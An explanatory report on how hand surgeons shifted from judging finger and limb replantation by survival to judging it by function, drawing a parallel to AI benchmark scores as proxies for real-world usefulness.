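# Judging replantation by function instead of survival, and what that suggests for measuring AI

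## Survival, function and the two ways of counting success

Replantation is the surgical reattachment of a finger, hand, arm or other body part that an injury has completely severed. Ronald Malt's team in Boston reattached the first arm in 1962, and for decades afterwards surgeons compared their results mainly by survival, meaning whether the reattached part kept its blood supply and stayed alive.

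A replanted finger can survive and still be of little use to its owner. In *Indications for replantation and factors that predict success*, Bregman and Nicholson (2023) ask whether good circulation is the result that matters most to someone left with a stiff, painful finger with no feeling. Success can also be counted by function, which covers what the patient can do with the hand or limb, how well it moves and feels, how strong it is and how much it hurts.

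People who build and buy artificial intelligence also have a quick measure, the benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It lets anyone compare two AI systems in an afternoon. Finding out whether a system helps the people who use it takes much longer.

### What the surgeon repairs

Reattaching a severed finger means repairing bone, tendons, nerves, arteries and veins. The surgeon first cuts away damaged and dirty tissue on both the finger and the stump, then trims the bone ends, which shortens the finger slightly but lets the softer tissues meet without strain. In *Functional outcome after digit replantation versus amputation*, Bott, Rachunek and colleagues (2022) report that surgeons in Tübingen, Germany, next fixed the bone with wires, sewed the tendons that bend and straighten the finger, and then joined the arteries, the nerves and finally the veins. Surgeons repair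 the vessels and nerves under a microscope, and the operation usually takes several hours.

A replanted finger needs arteries to bring blood in and veins to let it out. If the arteries work but the veins are blocked, the finger swells, turns dusky and can die, which is why some hospitals still put leeches on replanted fingers.

The alternative to replantation is revision amputation, in which the surgeon trims and closes the stump. The Tübingen surgeons kept as much length as they could and cut the nerves back by about two centimetres to prevent a painful nerve ending from forming near the new fingertip. The American Society for Surgery of the Hand advises in its patient guide, *Arm, Hand and Finger Replantation*, that revision amputation sometimes gives a better and faster recovery, even when replantation is possible.

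### Days for blood, months or years for nerves

The surgeon learns in the operating room whether blood has returned to the finger. Bregman and Nicholson write that restoring the flow gives the surgeon "immediate gratification", and count this among the biases a surgeon should watch for.

The next few days show whether blood flow will last. Nurses check the finger's colour, warmth and swelling, and how quickly its colour returns after they press it. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Postoperative vascular compromise after digital replantation or revascularization*, reviewed the records of 671 fingers treated at a hospital in Ningbo, China. Circulation problems developed in 19.1% of them, and staff first noted 87.5% of those cases within 48 hours of the start of the operation. Most of the 671 fingers had still been partly attached before surgery. Among the 175 that were completely severed,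 34.3% developed circulation problems, and staff saved half of those, at least in part.

Surgeons in Tübingen attempted to replant 80 fingers and later had to remove 36 of them. That is a high failure rate, as survival rates reported elsewhere are usually above 80%. The removals came after nine days on average and none came later than day 20, so the surgeons knew within about three weeks which fingers had survived.

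Nerves recover on a different timescale. A nerve fibre is a long, thin extension of a single cell. As Grinsell and Keating explain in *Peripheral Nerve Reconstruction after Injury* (2014), a surgeon repairing a cut nerve can line up bundles of fibres but cannot join the fibres one by one. The fibres beyond the cut start to die back within a day or two, leaving empty tubes. New sprouts then have to grow from the living side, across the join and down those tubes until they reach skin or muscle. They grow one to two millimetres a day, and as of 2014 no treatment could speed this up.

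At a regrowth rate of a millimetre a day, recovery from a nerve cut at the wrist takes at least 100 days, because many of the hand's muscles are about 100 millimetres away. From the shoulder the distance can reach a metre, and regrowth takes more than two or three years. The American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons' *Replantation*, another patient guide, puts nerve growth at about an inch a month, so the number of inches between the cut and the fingertip is the minimum number of months before the patient may feel anything there.

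In a replanted hand or arm, muscle also wastes until its nerve grows back, losing 60 to 80% of its volume in about four months. Surgeons generally expect the chance of useful movement to be gone after 12 to 18 months. A replanted finger avoids this problem because the muscles that move it are in the hand and forearm and usually keep their nerves, so only feeling has to return. Feeling also returns slowly, and *Sensory Neurotization of the Ulnar Nerve, Surgical Techniques and Functional Outcomes*, a review of nerve surgery, cites an estimate that it keeps improving for three to five years after the injury.

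Tendons fall somewhere in between. *The impact of different early rehabilitation initiation times on functional recovery* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-week programme for patients with a repaired finger tendon. For the first three weeks, a therapist mostly moves the finger for the patient. The patient moves it increasingly over the next three weeks, then does resistance and grip training for the last six. These patients had no severed nerves or fractures that needed fixing. A replanted finger has both, so 12 weeks is probably too short for replantation. *Is Replantation Associated With Better Hand Function After Traumatic Hand Amputation* (Pyörny, Luukinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that patients at Tampere in Finland were monitored on the ward for five to seven days, then had at least three to six months of intensive rehabilitation.

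### How a living finger can be stiff, numb or painful

Stiffness comes largely from scar tissue. Tendons work by sliding, and in the hand they slide through a very tight space. Healing produces scar between the tendon's two cut ends, where the surgeon wants it, but also forms adhesions, which are scars that bind the tendon to the tissue around it. Early movement keeps the tendon free, but too much force snaps the repair, and moving a finger is unsafe while its bone is still loose. In Wu and colleagues' study, 12.5% of patients who started exercises within 48 hours developed adhesions, compared with 37.5% of those who started after 72 hours. The study wasn't randomized, so the early starters may have had other advantages.

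Numbness results when too few nerve fibres arrive. Grinsell and Keating repeat a surgeon's rule of thumb that half the fibres fail at every join. Bridging a gap with a piece of spare nerve creates two joins, so a quarter get through. Grinsell and Keating also cite a meta-analysis of repairs to two of the main nerves serving the hand, in which only 42.6% of patients regained satisfactory feeling.

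Replanted fingers can hurt for several reasons. Nerve fibres that miss their tube keep growing in a tangle, which can become a tender lump called a neuroma. Cold intolerance is also common, and its symptoms include pain, numbness and swelling. *Correlation of volumetric flow rate and skin blood flow with cold intolerance* cites reports of it in as many as 100% of replanted fingers.

Bott and colleagues measured 14 replanted fingers and found that they bent through 58% of the range of the matching finger on the other hand. The sample is small, and surgeons had fused a joint in six of the patients, which accounts for some of the stiffness. Still, the figure is close to the 60 to 80% of original use that most doctors consider an excellent result, according to the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons.

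Further surgery can help. According to Hoh, Geis and colleagues (2024) in *Surgical Management of Secondary Complex Microsurgical Reconstructions after Amputation and Severe Trauma*, recovery levels off at about four to six months, and surgeons then consider operating again, most often to free a stuck tendon. The last operation on the academy's list of later procedures is amputation, for a part that does not work or has become painful. If a surgeon removes a replanted finger for that reason after a year, the replantation was a success judged by survival but a failure judged by function.

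Survival is a proxy, a quantity that people measure in place of the one they care about because it is quicker or cheaper to obtain. An outcome measure records the result people wanted, after the treatment has been in use. One example is the DASH (Disabilities of the Arm, Shoulder and Hand), a 30-item questionnaire about daily activities, scored from 0 to 100, where lower is better. It is called a patient-reported outcome because the patient fills it in. The answers mean little until the patient has lived with the hand for a while, and Pyörny and colleagues waited at least 18 months.

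Survival is a fairly good proxy for function, which is what people want. A dead finger has no function, so survival is necessary, but it isn't sufficient.

### How an AI benchmark produces a score

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, define a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, add a third element, the "phenomenon" that the dataset and metric are meant to measure. In their example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school maths word problems, and the metric is "exact match".

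Suppose a problem asks how many rolls a baker has left after making 12 trays of 8 and selling 70. A program sends the problem to the AI model, which writes some working and an answer. The program picks out the final number and compares it with the stored answer, 26. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The program does this for every problem, without anyone having to read the answers, and the score is the share of ones, so a model with 900 right answers out of 1,000 scores 90%. Depending on how the program looks for answers, a model that writes "twenty-six" might score 0. Desai and colleagues instructed their models to reply in a fixed form, such as a bare number, to keep as many answers as possible scorable.

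A harder test can still use the same scoring method. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) contains 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge, each with a known answer that a machine can check. Other benchmarks use human graders or a second AI model as the judge. But Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 81.3% used exact matching, while fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query. Their review covers papers up to 2024, so it misses the newest benchmarks.

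A benchmark score is also a proxy, and it can fail to reflect usefulness in two ways. One is that the score may not measure the ability it is named after. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers and scales. A ruler measures length directly, while a benchmark tries to measure something abstract, like reasoning, that has no agreed unit. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked the models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. A good BBQ accuracy score may therefore mostly show that a model reasons well.

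The other gap is between the ability and its use. A model might solve every word problem in GSM8K and be no help to a teacher who wants to know why a pupil keeps getting them wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses the term predictive validity for whether a score predicts how a system performs once people use it. Researchers often don't check this. In Bean and colleagues' review, 31.2% of the papers compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, calls the problem an "evaluation gap" and states that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk".

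The link between a model's test scores and its usefulness is looser than the one between a replanted finger's survival and its function. A finger must survive to function, but a model can do badly at exam mathematics and still write a good letter.

### The comparator and the burden of use

Even a perfect measure of function would leave out two things that a patient needs to know.

Judging success by function requires a comparator, which is what would have happened otherwise. A 40-minute bus ride is an improvement for someone who used to walk for two hours, but not for someone who used to cycle the distance in 25 minutes. For a severed finger, the comparator is usually revision amputation, sometimes with a prosthesis. According to the academy's guide, surgeons would not reattach an index finger that they expected to be stiff, numb and painful, because it would get in the way of the other fingers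 and the hand would work better without it. They may well reattach a thumb, since a replanted thumb is usually better than any substitute. For an AI system, the natural comparator is often the same person doing the same job without it.

The other is the burden of use, which is the time, effort and money a person must spend before a treatment or system is useful to them. After replantation, the patient often spends a week or more in hospital, then months in therapy, and may need further operations. Bregman and Nicholson advise surgeons to be frank about this with a patient who needs to return to work at once and whose injury is a borderline case. With AI, the burden includes writing the instructions and checking the output.

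A survival rate of 80% carries no information about either, and neither does a benchmark score of 90%.

### What a precedent can do

Hand surgeons have changed what they count as success, but slowly and only partly. Hoh and colleagues write that nobody should consider a replantation successful until the part works again. Two years earlier, Bott and colleagues still described success in finger replantation as based mainly on survival rates. Pyörny and colleagues found only a few studies that had asked patients to score the result. People who evaluate AI may be able to learn from how that change went.

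The comparison between replantation and AI is this report's own and does not come from the surgeons or AI researchers it cites. Surgeons kept tabulating survival long after they knew that a living finger could be useless, so perhaps AI developers will keep reporting benchmark scores long after they have stopped trusting them. This is a guess that only evidence about AI can settle. Statisticians have a formal theory of when a substitute measure is good enough, which is a stricter test than any historical parallel. The comparison also calls for caution because a developer who knows the test can train a model to pass it, whereas nerves grow a millimetre or two a day regardless of what surgeons measure.

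## The first reattached limbs and the first functional scales, 1962 to 1982

Recent reviews of replantation describe a shift in surgeons' goals from keeping reattached parts alive to making them work. Chang (2024), in *Current trends in digital replantation*, writes that the field has moved on from "solely looking at survival rates" and that surgeons increasingly regard a replanted finger without feeling or function as unacceptable. The early cases only partly fit this account. The surgeons who reattached the first arm worried from the start about whether it would work, but it took another 16 years for surgeons to have a widely used scale for grading function.

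### Everett Knowles's arm

On 23 May 1962 Everett Knowles, a 12-year-old Little League pitcher from Somerville, Massachusetts, was riding on the side of a freight train when he hit a bridge abutment. The impact severed his right arm two to three inches below the shoulder joint. Time magazine reported that June that surgeons at Massachusetts General Hospital had felt able for ten years to reattach a limb, but had never had a suitable patient. Most severed limbs are too badly mangled to reattach. Knowles was in good condition, and so was his arm, apart from the tear at the top.

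Ronald Malt, the chief resident surgeon, called in specialists for each kind of tissue. They put the arm in chipped ice, flushed its blood vessels and took X-rays to check that the arteries were open all the way to the fingertips. Then they joined the two main veins and the main artery, and blood flowed into the arm again about three and a half hours after the accident. Robert Shaw, who spoke for the hospital, said the team "rejoiced at the pinking up of the arm". An orthopaedic surgeon fixed the bone with a steel rod. The surgeons postponed repairing the three main nerves, but held the ends of each together with a single stitch to keep them from shrinking. The work took eight hours, including repairs to the boy's left hand.

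Malt telephoned Everett's parents at 11 p.m. In *My boy's arm was severed and reattached but he wouldn't cry!* (Knowles and Gaines, 1963), his mother recalls hearing that the operation had been successful but having no idea what the word meant. She avoided the newspapers and did not realise for at least a week that the arm had come off and surgeons had put it back. At that hour, "successful" could only mean that the boy was stable and blood was reaching his hand.

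The surgeons knew that reattaching the boy's arm did not mean he would be able to use it. Malt feared that a useless arm could turn him into "a psychic invalid". Shaw told Time that the boy faced two or three years of hard work, and that a completely numb arm would be "only a dangling decoration, and no triumph". Time wrote that it was too early to tell how well the operation had gone. In the closest American precedent, surgeons had reattached the leg of a mechanic in California, but had to remove it after seven months because of a bone infection.

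About three months after the accident, surgeons grafted the nerves. Time's *Medicine* column reported that Everett's parents were delighted when he complained of severe pain in the arm and sometimes in the fingers, because they had been waiting for a sign of feeling. About 20 months after the grafts, he had feeling in his fingers, could write his name and could lift a ten-pound weight with the arm. At a millimetre a day, a nerve grows about 60 centimetres in 20 months, roughly the distance from the break to a boy's fingertips.

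Malt published the case in a medical journal in 1964, when he had results of this kind to report, and in 1972 he published a follow-up whose title emphasized use, *Long-Term Utility of Replanted Arms*. According to eMedicine, a clinical reference work, a later report on Knowles described "some functional recovery" after surgeons had rerouted tendons in the arm and fused the wrist. The result was modest and took several operations, but Malt's team had never promised more.

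### Wang Cunbo's hand and the Shanghai results

On 2 January 1963, Chen Zhongwei and colleagues at Shanghai Sixth People's Hospital spent eight hours reattaching the right hand of a young factory worker, Wang Cunbo. The Shanghai Jiao Tong University School of Medicine calls this the world's first successful limb replantation. Malt had operated seven months earlier, but Chen's team was the first to publish in a medical journal, in 1963.

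The hospital's orthopaedics department described the case about nine years later in *毛主席哲学思想指引断肢再植不断发展*, whose title means "Chairman Mao's philosophical thought guides the continuing development of limb replantation". A punch press had cut the hand off cleanly, and the surgeons joined equal numbers of main arteries and veins. On the second day the hand began to swell and turn shiny and cool. If the pressure inside a swollen hand rises above the pressure in its arteries, blood can no longer get in and the hand dies. The surgeons made small cuts in the skin on the back of the hand to let fluid out, raised the arm and waited. The swelling went down and the patient kept the hand.

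They tried the same remedy on their next patient, whose arm a machine had torn off. The swelling didn't stop, and the man lost so much blood through the cuts that he went into shock. The surgeons had to amputate the arm again to save his life. Comparing the two cases, they concluded that the veins were the problem. A normal limb has a few arteries carrying fast blood at high pressure and many more veins carrying slow blood at low pressure, so if a surgeon joins equal numbers of each, blood enters the limb faster than it drains. In the second patient the damaged veins had also narrowed where the surgeons repaired them. From then on they joined more veins than arteries, which largely cured the swelling.

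This is good clinical reasoning, but it is all about survival. The department's account of Wang's case ends with the hand saved. The paper addresses four problems: swelling, spasm in the blood vessels, how long a part can last without blood, and the tiny vessels of the fingers. Its main results are also survival rates. Between January 1963 and June 1971 the hospital reattached 87 limbs, of which 72 survived (83%). Of the 144 fingers it had reattached since the Cultural Revolution began in 1966, 81 survived (56%). These rates were high for the time. *The clinical application history of microsurgery* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) gives success rates of 65.8% for arms and 31.1% for fingers from a meeting in Guangzhou in 1972.

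The Shanghai paper does describe function, mostly in terms of work. One photograph shows a patient back at his job in the mountains of Zhejiang after surgeons reattached his hand, which had gone 36 hours without blood. The text says the hand recovered "a certain" amount of function. The paper was written during the Cultural Revolution to show medicine serving workers, so such pictures suited its purpose, but they don't show how many of the 72 surviving limbs recovered as much function.

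The 36-hour hand also shows what a survival count can miss. Surgeons in Hong Kong later treated 187 hand parts that had been cut off or had lost their blood supply, some of them for as long as 16 hours. The delay made no difference to whether a part survived, but it worsened function, so a hospital that tracked only survival would have seen no reason to operate sooner.

### Komatsu and Tamai's thumb

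A finger is harder to replant than an arm because its blood vessels are smaller. Starting in 1959, Susumu Tamai's group in Nara, Japan, had practised on 500 dog limbs and found that vessels less than three millimetres across usually blocked when surgeons stitched them with ordinary instruments. Tamai recalled in a 1982 paper that Malt's success and an American surgeon's use of a microscope encouraged the group to try microsurgery in 1964. The group asked local doctors to send them every amputated finger or hand.

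After many failures, Komatsu and Tamai replanted the thumb of a 28-year-old man in July 1965. He had lost it at the joint where the thumb meets the hand. They joined two arteries and two veins under a microscope during a four-and-a-half-hour operation, and in Tamai's words the thumb "survived uneventfully". When the group presented the case to Japanese hand surgeons in Tokyo the following March, most of the audience didn't believe that anyone had joined vessels less than a millimetre wide. The case caused a sensation in New York in November 1967.

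According to *50+ years of replantation surgery experience*, a review of the field, the patient left hospital after 40 days and returned to his old job four months after the injury. At 200 days he had only slight wasting and some loss of feeling. So he had probably been back at work for months when the Tokyo audience heard about his thumb, yet the argument was about blood vessels. That makes some sense, since people who doubt that a thumb is alive are unlikely to ask how well it grips.

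The thumb was also a good place to start, because movement matters less in a thumb than in a finger. Surgeons elsewhere took up replantation enthusiastically, but *50+ years of replantation surgery experience* reports that the fingers they replanted often lacked feeling and function, and some were painful.

### What surgeons knew and what they counted

Chinese surgeons are credited with saying that survival without restoration of function is not success. The saying probably comes from a report McDowell published in 1973 from the American Replantation Mission to China, a group of visiting surgeons. Wayne Morrison cites both that report and a 1974 report on replantation in China by O'Brien, an Australian surgeon, in the history of the field that opens *Extremity Replantation* (Salyapongse, Poore and colleagues, 2015). The link between the saying and the mission is unconfirmed, so the saying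 is weak evidence of what surgeons in Shanghai believed. If they did say it, they said it at about the time their hospital was reporting results of 83% and 56%.

These two facts are compatible. Shaw's remark about a dangling decoration shows that a surgeon could hold the same view in 1962, within weeks of the first operation. But surgeons then had no agreed way to record function, whereas survival is a yes or no that every hospital defines in roughly the same way. They also had so few patients that they could simply describe each result, such as a boy being able to write his name. They needed a scale once they had many results to compare, as with 72 living limbs.

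Before functional scales, surgeons who wanted to show function often relied on photographs. *Upper extremity replantation* (1977), from the hand surgery division at the University of New Mexico, includes photographs of an 18-year-old's replanted thumb after eight months, one of which demonstrates its function. Such a photograph is evidence about one thumb, but readers can't use it to judge whether New Mexico gets better results than Shanghai.

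*CHEN's criteria for postoperative functional evaluation of severed limbs replantation*, a Chinese review, dates the first widely used functional scale to 1978, when Chen proposed a set of grades. The review says evaluation developed from survival to functional recovery. That is true of the published measures but less true of what surgeons wanted, and the change still isn't complete. A recent review, Xing and Tang's *Digital and upper limb replantation*, places function and feeling among the "future targets" for true success in replanted fingers.

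### Chen's four grades

Chen's scale rates a replanted limb on the patient's ability to work and on the limb's range of movement, return of feeling and muscle strength. Medical Algorithms, a clinical reference site, lists the grades as follows.

| Grade | Work | Range of movement | Feeling | Muscle strength (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Resumes regular work | Over 60% of normal | Complete or nearly complete | 4 or 5 |
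| II | Resumes some suitable work | Over 40% | Nearly complete | 3 or 4 |
| III | Manages the activities of daily life | Over 30% | Partial | 3 |
| IV | No useful function | Under 30% | None, or limited | 0 to 2 |

On the usual scale of muscle strength, 5 is normal and 3 means that a muscle can lift the body part against gravity but not against any added resistance. A limb can therefore get Chen's top grade, grade I, even if it has lost more than a third of its movement and some of its strength. Chen was grading limbs against what replantation could achieve rather than against a normal limb.

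A patient's four results can fall in different grades. An office worker whose replanted hand moves through half its normal range has grade II movement, but if she is back at her old desk, her result for work is grade I. A bricklayer with an identical hand might never lay bricks again. Including work makes the scale more meaningful to patients, but it makes the grade depend partly on the job they had before the accident. The scale also omits pain, though pain can be the reason a patient stops using a hand.

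In *Long-term outcome following upper extremity replantation after major traumatic amputation*, Mattiassich, Rittenschober and colleagues (2017) examined 16 people in Austria an average of 13.5 years after surgeons had reattached an arm or hand. Five of the limbs had still been partly attached before surgery. Each patient received a Chen grade and filled in the DASH, a questionnaire scored from 0 (best) to 100 (worst). The six patients with grade I had an average DASH score of 25, and the eight with grade II averaged 53, so the grades broadly agree with the patients' own reports.

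Chen's grades and DASH scores can disagree badly for individual patients. The only grade IV patient, who had no feeling in the limb and could not grip forceps, scored 42.5 on the DASH, close to the group average. One grade II patient scored 94.8, which would mean almost total disability. That score looks suspicious because the same patient got the maximum on a separate test of independence in daily life. The patient may have read the DASH scale backwards. Another grade II patient also couldn't grip forceps and had pain that none of Chen's four columns would have recorded, rated at 6 out of 10 at rest and 9 in use.

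### Points scores and the patient's own idea of a good result

Tamai measured function with a points score, which awards marks for separate items and adds them up, rather than assigning the patient a single grade as a grading scale does. A later example, the Chinese Society of Hand Surgery's *Provisional criteria for the functional assessment of digit replantation*, allows 20 points for movement. A thumb earns 10 of them if it can reach across to meet the fingers, 5 if it does so with difficulty and none if it can't. It earns another 10 if its two joints bend through more than 90 degrees in total, 5 if they bend less than that, and none if they are locked.

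Points can separate patients whom a four-grade scale would group together, and they leave less to the surgeon's judgement when the results are mixed. But the total also hides differences between results. A thumb that meets the fingers easily but has locked joints gets 10 points, the same as a thumb that bends a little but meets the fingers only with difficulty. A person who needs to hold a pen might much prefer one thumb to the other, but somebody had to decide in advance that they were worth the same.

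In 1981 Chen, Meyer, Kleinert and Beasley published a joint account of replantation at their hospitals in China, Switzerland and the United States that went further than either kind of scale. According to *50+ years of replantation surgery experience*, they argued that physiology and ability alone cannot measure function, which must also include the patient's "very personal perception of a successful outcome". They pointed out that concern about disfigurement varies a great deal between cultures. In some, people prefer a useless finger to a missing one whose work the other fingers have taken over, while in others they prefer the reverse.

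This is a striking position for Chen, who had published a scale without any such item three years earlier. It also fits the first case. The day after his operation, Everett Knowles asked his father whether he would ever pitch again, and his father said yes without knowing. Range of movement and strength grade are both relevant to the boy's question, but neither is enough to answer it.

Patients' own judgments can fail to distinguish a good replantation from a poor one. All 16 of the Austrian patients said they would have the operation again, including the one with grade IV and the one with severe pain. Their answer deserves weight because they live with the arms, but none of them had tried living without the limb, and a person can be grateful to have kept an arm that does very little. A question to which everyone answers yes can't help a surgeon compare two techniques, and testing with the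 forceps would tell the surgeon more.

### Useful results per attempt

Once surgeons have some definition of a useful result, they can combine it with survival. The share of attempts that end in a useful limb is the survival rate multiplied by the share of survivors that are useful:

useful results per attempt = survival rate × useful share of survivors

*Major amputation of the upper extremity* (Daoutis, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 1995) reports on 47 patients treated in Athens between 1986 and 1993 for injuries to the hand or arm. Forty-two of the 47 limbs (89%) survived, and 37 of those 42 (88%) were useful, so 79% of attempts succeeded when judged by function.

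The gap between survival and function is wider in *La replantation digitale, résultats et complications* (El Idrissi, Elibrahimi and colleagues, 2016), which describes 18 fingers and thumbs that surgeons replanted in Fez, Morocco. Thirteen survived (72%). Eight of those 13 did well (62%), so 44% of all attempts succeeded by function.

By coincidence, both series lost five parts at each step, going from 47 to 42 surviving and 37 useful in Athens, and from 18 to 13 and 8 in Fez. Counting only survival would therefore have missed half of the failures in each series. The formula also shows how much there is to gain at each step. If every finger in Fez had survived, and the same share of survivors had been useful, the success rate would have risen from 44% to 62%. Making every survivor useful, with no change in survival, would have raised it to 72%. The first estimate is probably too high, because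 a finger that only just survives is likely to work less well than the rest.

Only 19 of the 47 limbs in Athens were completely severed, and by a strict definition only those count as replantations. Of the 19, 14 (74%) survived, as did all 28 of the partly attached limbs. The paper doesn't report how many of the five useless limbs were in each group. If all five had been completely severed, 9 of the 19 attempts (47%) would have given useful results, and if none had, 14 (74%) would have. Both rates are below the headline figure of 79%. The Fez series also includes some partly attached fingers.

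Success rates also depend on which patients are counted. Mattiassich and colleagues excluded one person whose replanted limb was later amputated. Of the remaining 16 patients, 14 (88%) had grade I or II results, but counting the excluded patient as a failure lowers the rate to 14 of 17 (82%). None of these figures include people whose injuries looked so bad that surgeons never attempted replantation, so a hospital can raise its success rate by turning down difficult cases.

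The definition of "useful" may matter more than any of this. Daoutis and colleagues in Athens set a low bar, classing a limb as useless only if the patient had no use of it by Chen's criteria. Four of the five useless limbs had severe crushing and nerve damage at the elbow. The fifth was a hand severed at mid-palm, and the patient did not follow the rehabilitation programme, so even a living hand with a good prospect of recovery could fail for reasons that had little to do with the operation.

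In Fez, El Idrissi and colleagues counted a finger as a functional success only if it regained its full range of movement, both when the patient moved it and when someone else did, with no further surgery and no complications. They also cite an earlier French series of 46 finger replantations in which 37% failed and about one case in five had a satisfactory functional result. The Greek success rate was nearly twice the Moroccan one, but that doesn't show that the Greek surgeons were better, because the two groups treated different parts of the body and used different tests. Everett Knowles could write his name but needed tendon transfers and a fused wrist, so he would certainly have failed the test in Fez, though he would probably have passed the one in Athens.

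## The single finger and the demands of rehabilitation

When a finger is severed near its base, function affects whether surgeons operate as well as how they grade the result. *50+ years of replantation surgery experience* describes the rules that a team in Vienna published in 1978. The team wrote that surgeons should always replant a thumb, but should replant any other single finger only if the patient needed it for a job, a skill or a hobby.

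### Two tendons in a tight sheath

Two tendons bend each finger, and muscles in the forearm pull both. The flexor digitorum superficialis (FDS) attaches to the middle of the finger's three bones and bends the middle joint. The flexor digitorum profundus lies deeper and runs to the last bone, where it bends the fingertip. If a saw cuts the finger between the FDS attachment and the fingertip, it misses the FDS, so the middle joint keeps a working tendon whatever happens to the deeper one. A cut closer to the palm usually goes through both. The surgeon then has to repair two tendons in zone II, where they run together through a narrow sheath and easily get stuck in scar.

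*The results of replantation after amputation of a single finger* (Urbaniak, Roth and colleagues, 1985) reviewed 59 consecutive patients an average of 53 months after surgeons had replanted one finger. Fifty-one of the fingers (86%) survived. Those cut on the fingertip side of the FDS tendon's attachment moved through an average of 82 degrees at the middle joint, compared with 35 degrees for those cut on the palm side. A healthy middle joint bends about 100 degrees, so a finger with 82 degrees of motion is slightly stiff, while one with 35 probably can't close around a hammer handle.

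Survival depended on the patient's age, the surgeons' experience with replantation and the number of blood vessels they joined. Movement depended mostly on where the cut was. Urbaniak and colleagues concluded that replantation was justified on the fingertip side of the attachment but "seldom indicated" on the palm side. Chen and others had already reported better results on the fingertip side in 1981. The rule was also practical, because a surgeon can see where the cut is before deciding whether to operate.

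Soucacos, Beris and colleagues studied 67 single fingers that had all survived replantation (*Current indications for single digit replantation*, 1995). They argued that surgeons should not have tried to replant a finger if it does not move and the patient works around it. Of 28 fingers cut at the middle joint or nearer the palm, 11 bent about as well as fingers cut just beyond where the FDS tendon attaches. Only two of those 11 had been completely severed. Eighteen of the 28 patients had further surgery without gaining much function.

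### How a stiff finger hinders the hand

In a 1980 article called *Why I hate the index finger*, a surgeon named White complained that an injured index finger spoils the work of the others by "standing in the way, fully extended, inviting disaster". The patient learns to pick things up between the thumb and middle finger, and the index finger gets knocked.

The middle, ring and little fingers can hinder one another in a different way, because their deep tendons share a muscle. If one tendon is too short, it reaches the end of its travel early and stops the muscle from pulling the others any further. Surgeons call this the quadriga effect. Schannen, Cohen-Tanugi and colleagues (2017) measured it in five cadaver specimens in *A Novel Cadaveric Model of the Quadriga Effect*. When they shortened the little finger's deep tendon by 10 millimetres, the middle fingertip stopped an average of 14 millimetres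 short of the palm and the ring fingertip 10 millimetres short. A tendon stuck in scar can have the same effect, so a replanted finger can weaken the grip of uninjured fingers.

### What patients reported

Urbaniak's rule came from comparing replanted fingers with one another, but a patient needs to know how a replanted finger compares with a stump. *A Comparison of Functional Outcomes and Therapeutic Costs* (Zhu, Bao and Zheng, 2018) compares the two in 1,023 patients who had injured a single finger or thumb. A year after surgery, the patients filled in the Michigan Hand Outcomes Questionnaire (MHQ), which covers hand function, daily activities, work, pain, appearance and satisfaction, and is scored from 0 to 100, with higher scores being better. Index fingers did better after replantation than after revision amputation wherever the cut was, including near the base, but little fingers showed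 no benefit from replantation at any level.

The results for the ring finger reversed the rule. Replantation helped if the cut was on the palm side of the FDS attachment and made no difference if it was on the fingertip side. This is probably because the result of not replanting also depends on where the cut is. Someone who loses the end of a ring finger still has most of the finger and manages well without the rest. A finger replanted near the base bends badly, but the alternative is to have almost no finger.

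*Outcomes of single digit replantation for amputation proximal to the flexor digitorum superficialis insertion* (Wong, Banhidy and colleagues, 2022) pooled six studies of 182 replanted fingers that had been cut on the palm side of this tendon's attachment. The middle joint moved through 50 degrees on average, better than in 1985 but well short of the 82.5 degrees for fingers cut on the fingertip side. Even so, the average MHQ score was 85 after replantation and 77 after revision amputation. DASH scores also favoured replantation, at 12 against 18.5, but that difference could be due to chance. The MHQ asks about appearance and satisfaction, while the DASH is mostly about activities, so part of the MHQ gain may come from having a whole hand rather than from being able to do more with it.

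The eight-point MHQ advantage also overstates what a patient can expect on the day of the injury. Zhu and colleagues left out replantations that failed, and if the pooled averages do the same, they describe only patients whose finger survived. If a failed replantation leaves the patient where revision amputation would have, the expected gain is 0.86 × 8, or about seven points, with 86% survival, and about four points with the 55% survival in Tübingen. Pyörny and colleagues cite another review, which rated the evidence as low quality and judged the difference for single fingers other than the thumb probably too small to matter to patients.

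Surgeons still disagree about whether to replant a single finger. Thibedeau, Ramji and colleagues (2021), in *Single Digit Index Finger Amputation*, asked Canadian plastic surgeons and trainees about a clean cut through zone II of the index finger on the patient's dominant hand. Of the 228 who replied, 55% would replant it and 45% would not. Most of the large Nordic centres do not consider replanting a single finger in an adult, and StatPearls, a reference work for clinicians, still lists a single finger cut closer to the palm than the FDS tendon's attachment as a general contraindication.

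Among the Canadian surgeons who would not replant, 72.5% gave poor patient satisfaction as a reason. *Replantation vs revision amputation in single digit zone II amputations* (El-Diwany, Odobescu and colleagues, 2015) compared 17 patients who had a replanted finger with 14 who had a revision amputation. Satisfaction with function and appearance was similar in both groups, but the replantation patients were significantly more likely to say they would choose the same treatment again. The groups were small and the patients chose to take part, but the result does not support the surgeons' concern.

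### The first year after surgery

Rönkkö, Sletten and colleagues (2022), in *Indications, anaesthesia and postoperative protocol for replantation and revascularization in the hand*, surveyed the five largest replantation centres in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. Practice varied, but the usual course was roughly this:

| Time after surgery | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | The patient stays in bed and nurses check the finger every hour |
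| Days 2 and 3 | The patient gets up only to use the toilet |
| Days 4 and 5 | Hand therapy starts, with a removable splint |
| Days 5 to 7 | The patient goes home, with advice to stay mainly indoors for the first month and not to smoke |
| Week 8 | Light daily use starts, and surgeons remove the wires once the bone has healed |
| Month 3 | The patient starts to use more force |
| Month 6 | Heavy lifting is allowed |
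| Month 12 | Final visit |

In between, the patient sees a therapist or surgeon one to four times a month and does exercises at home.

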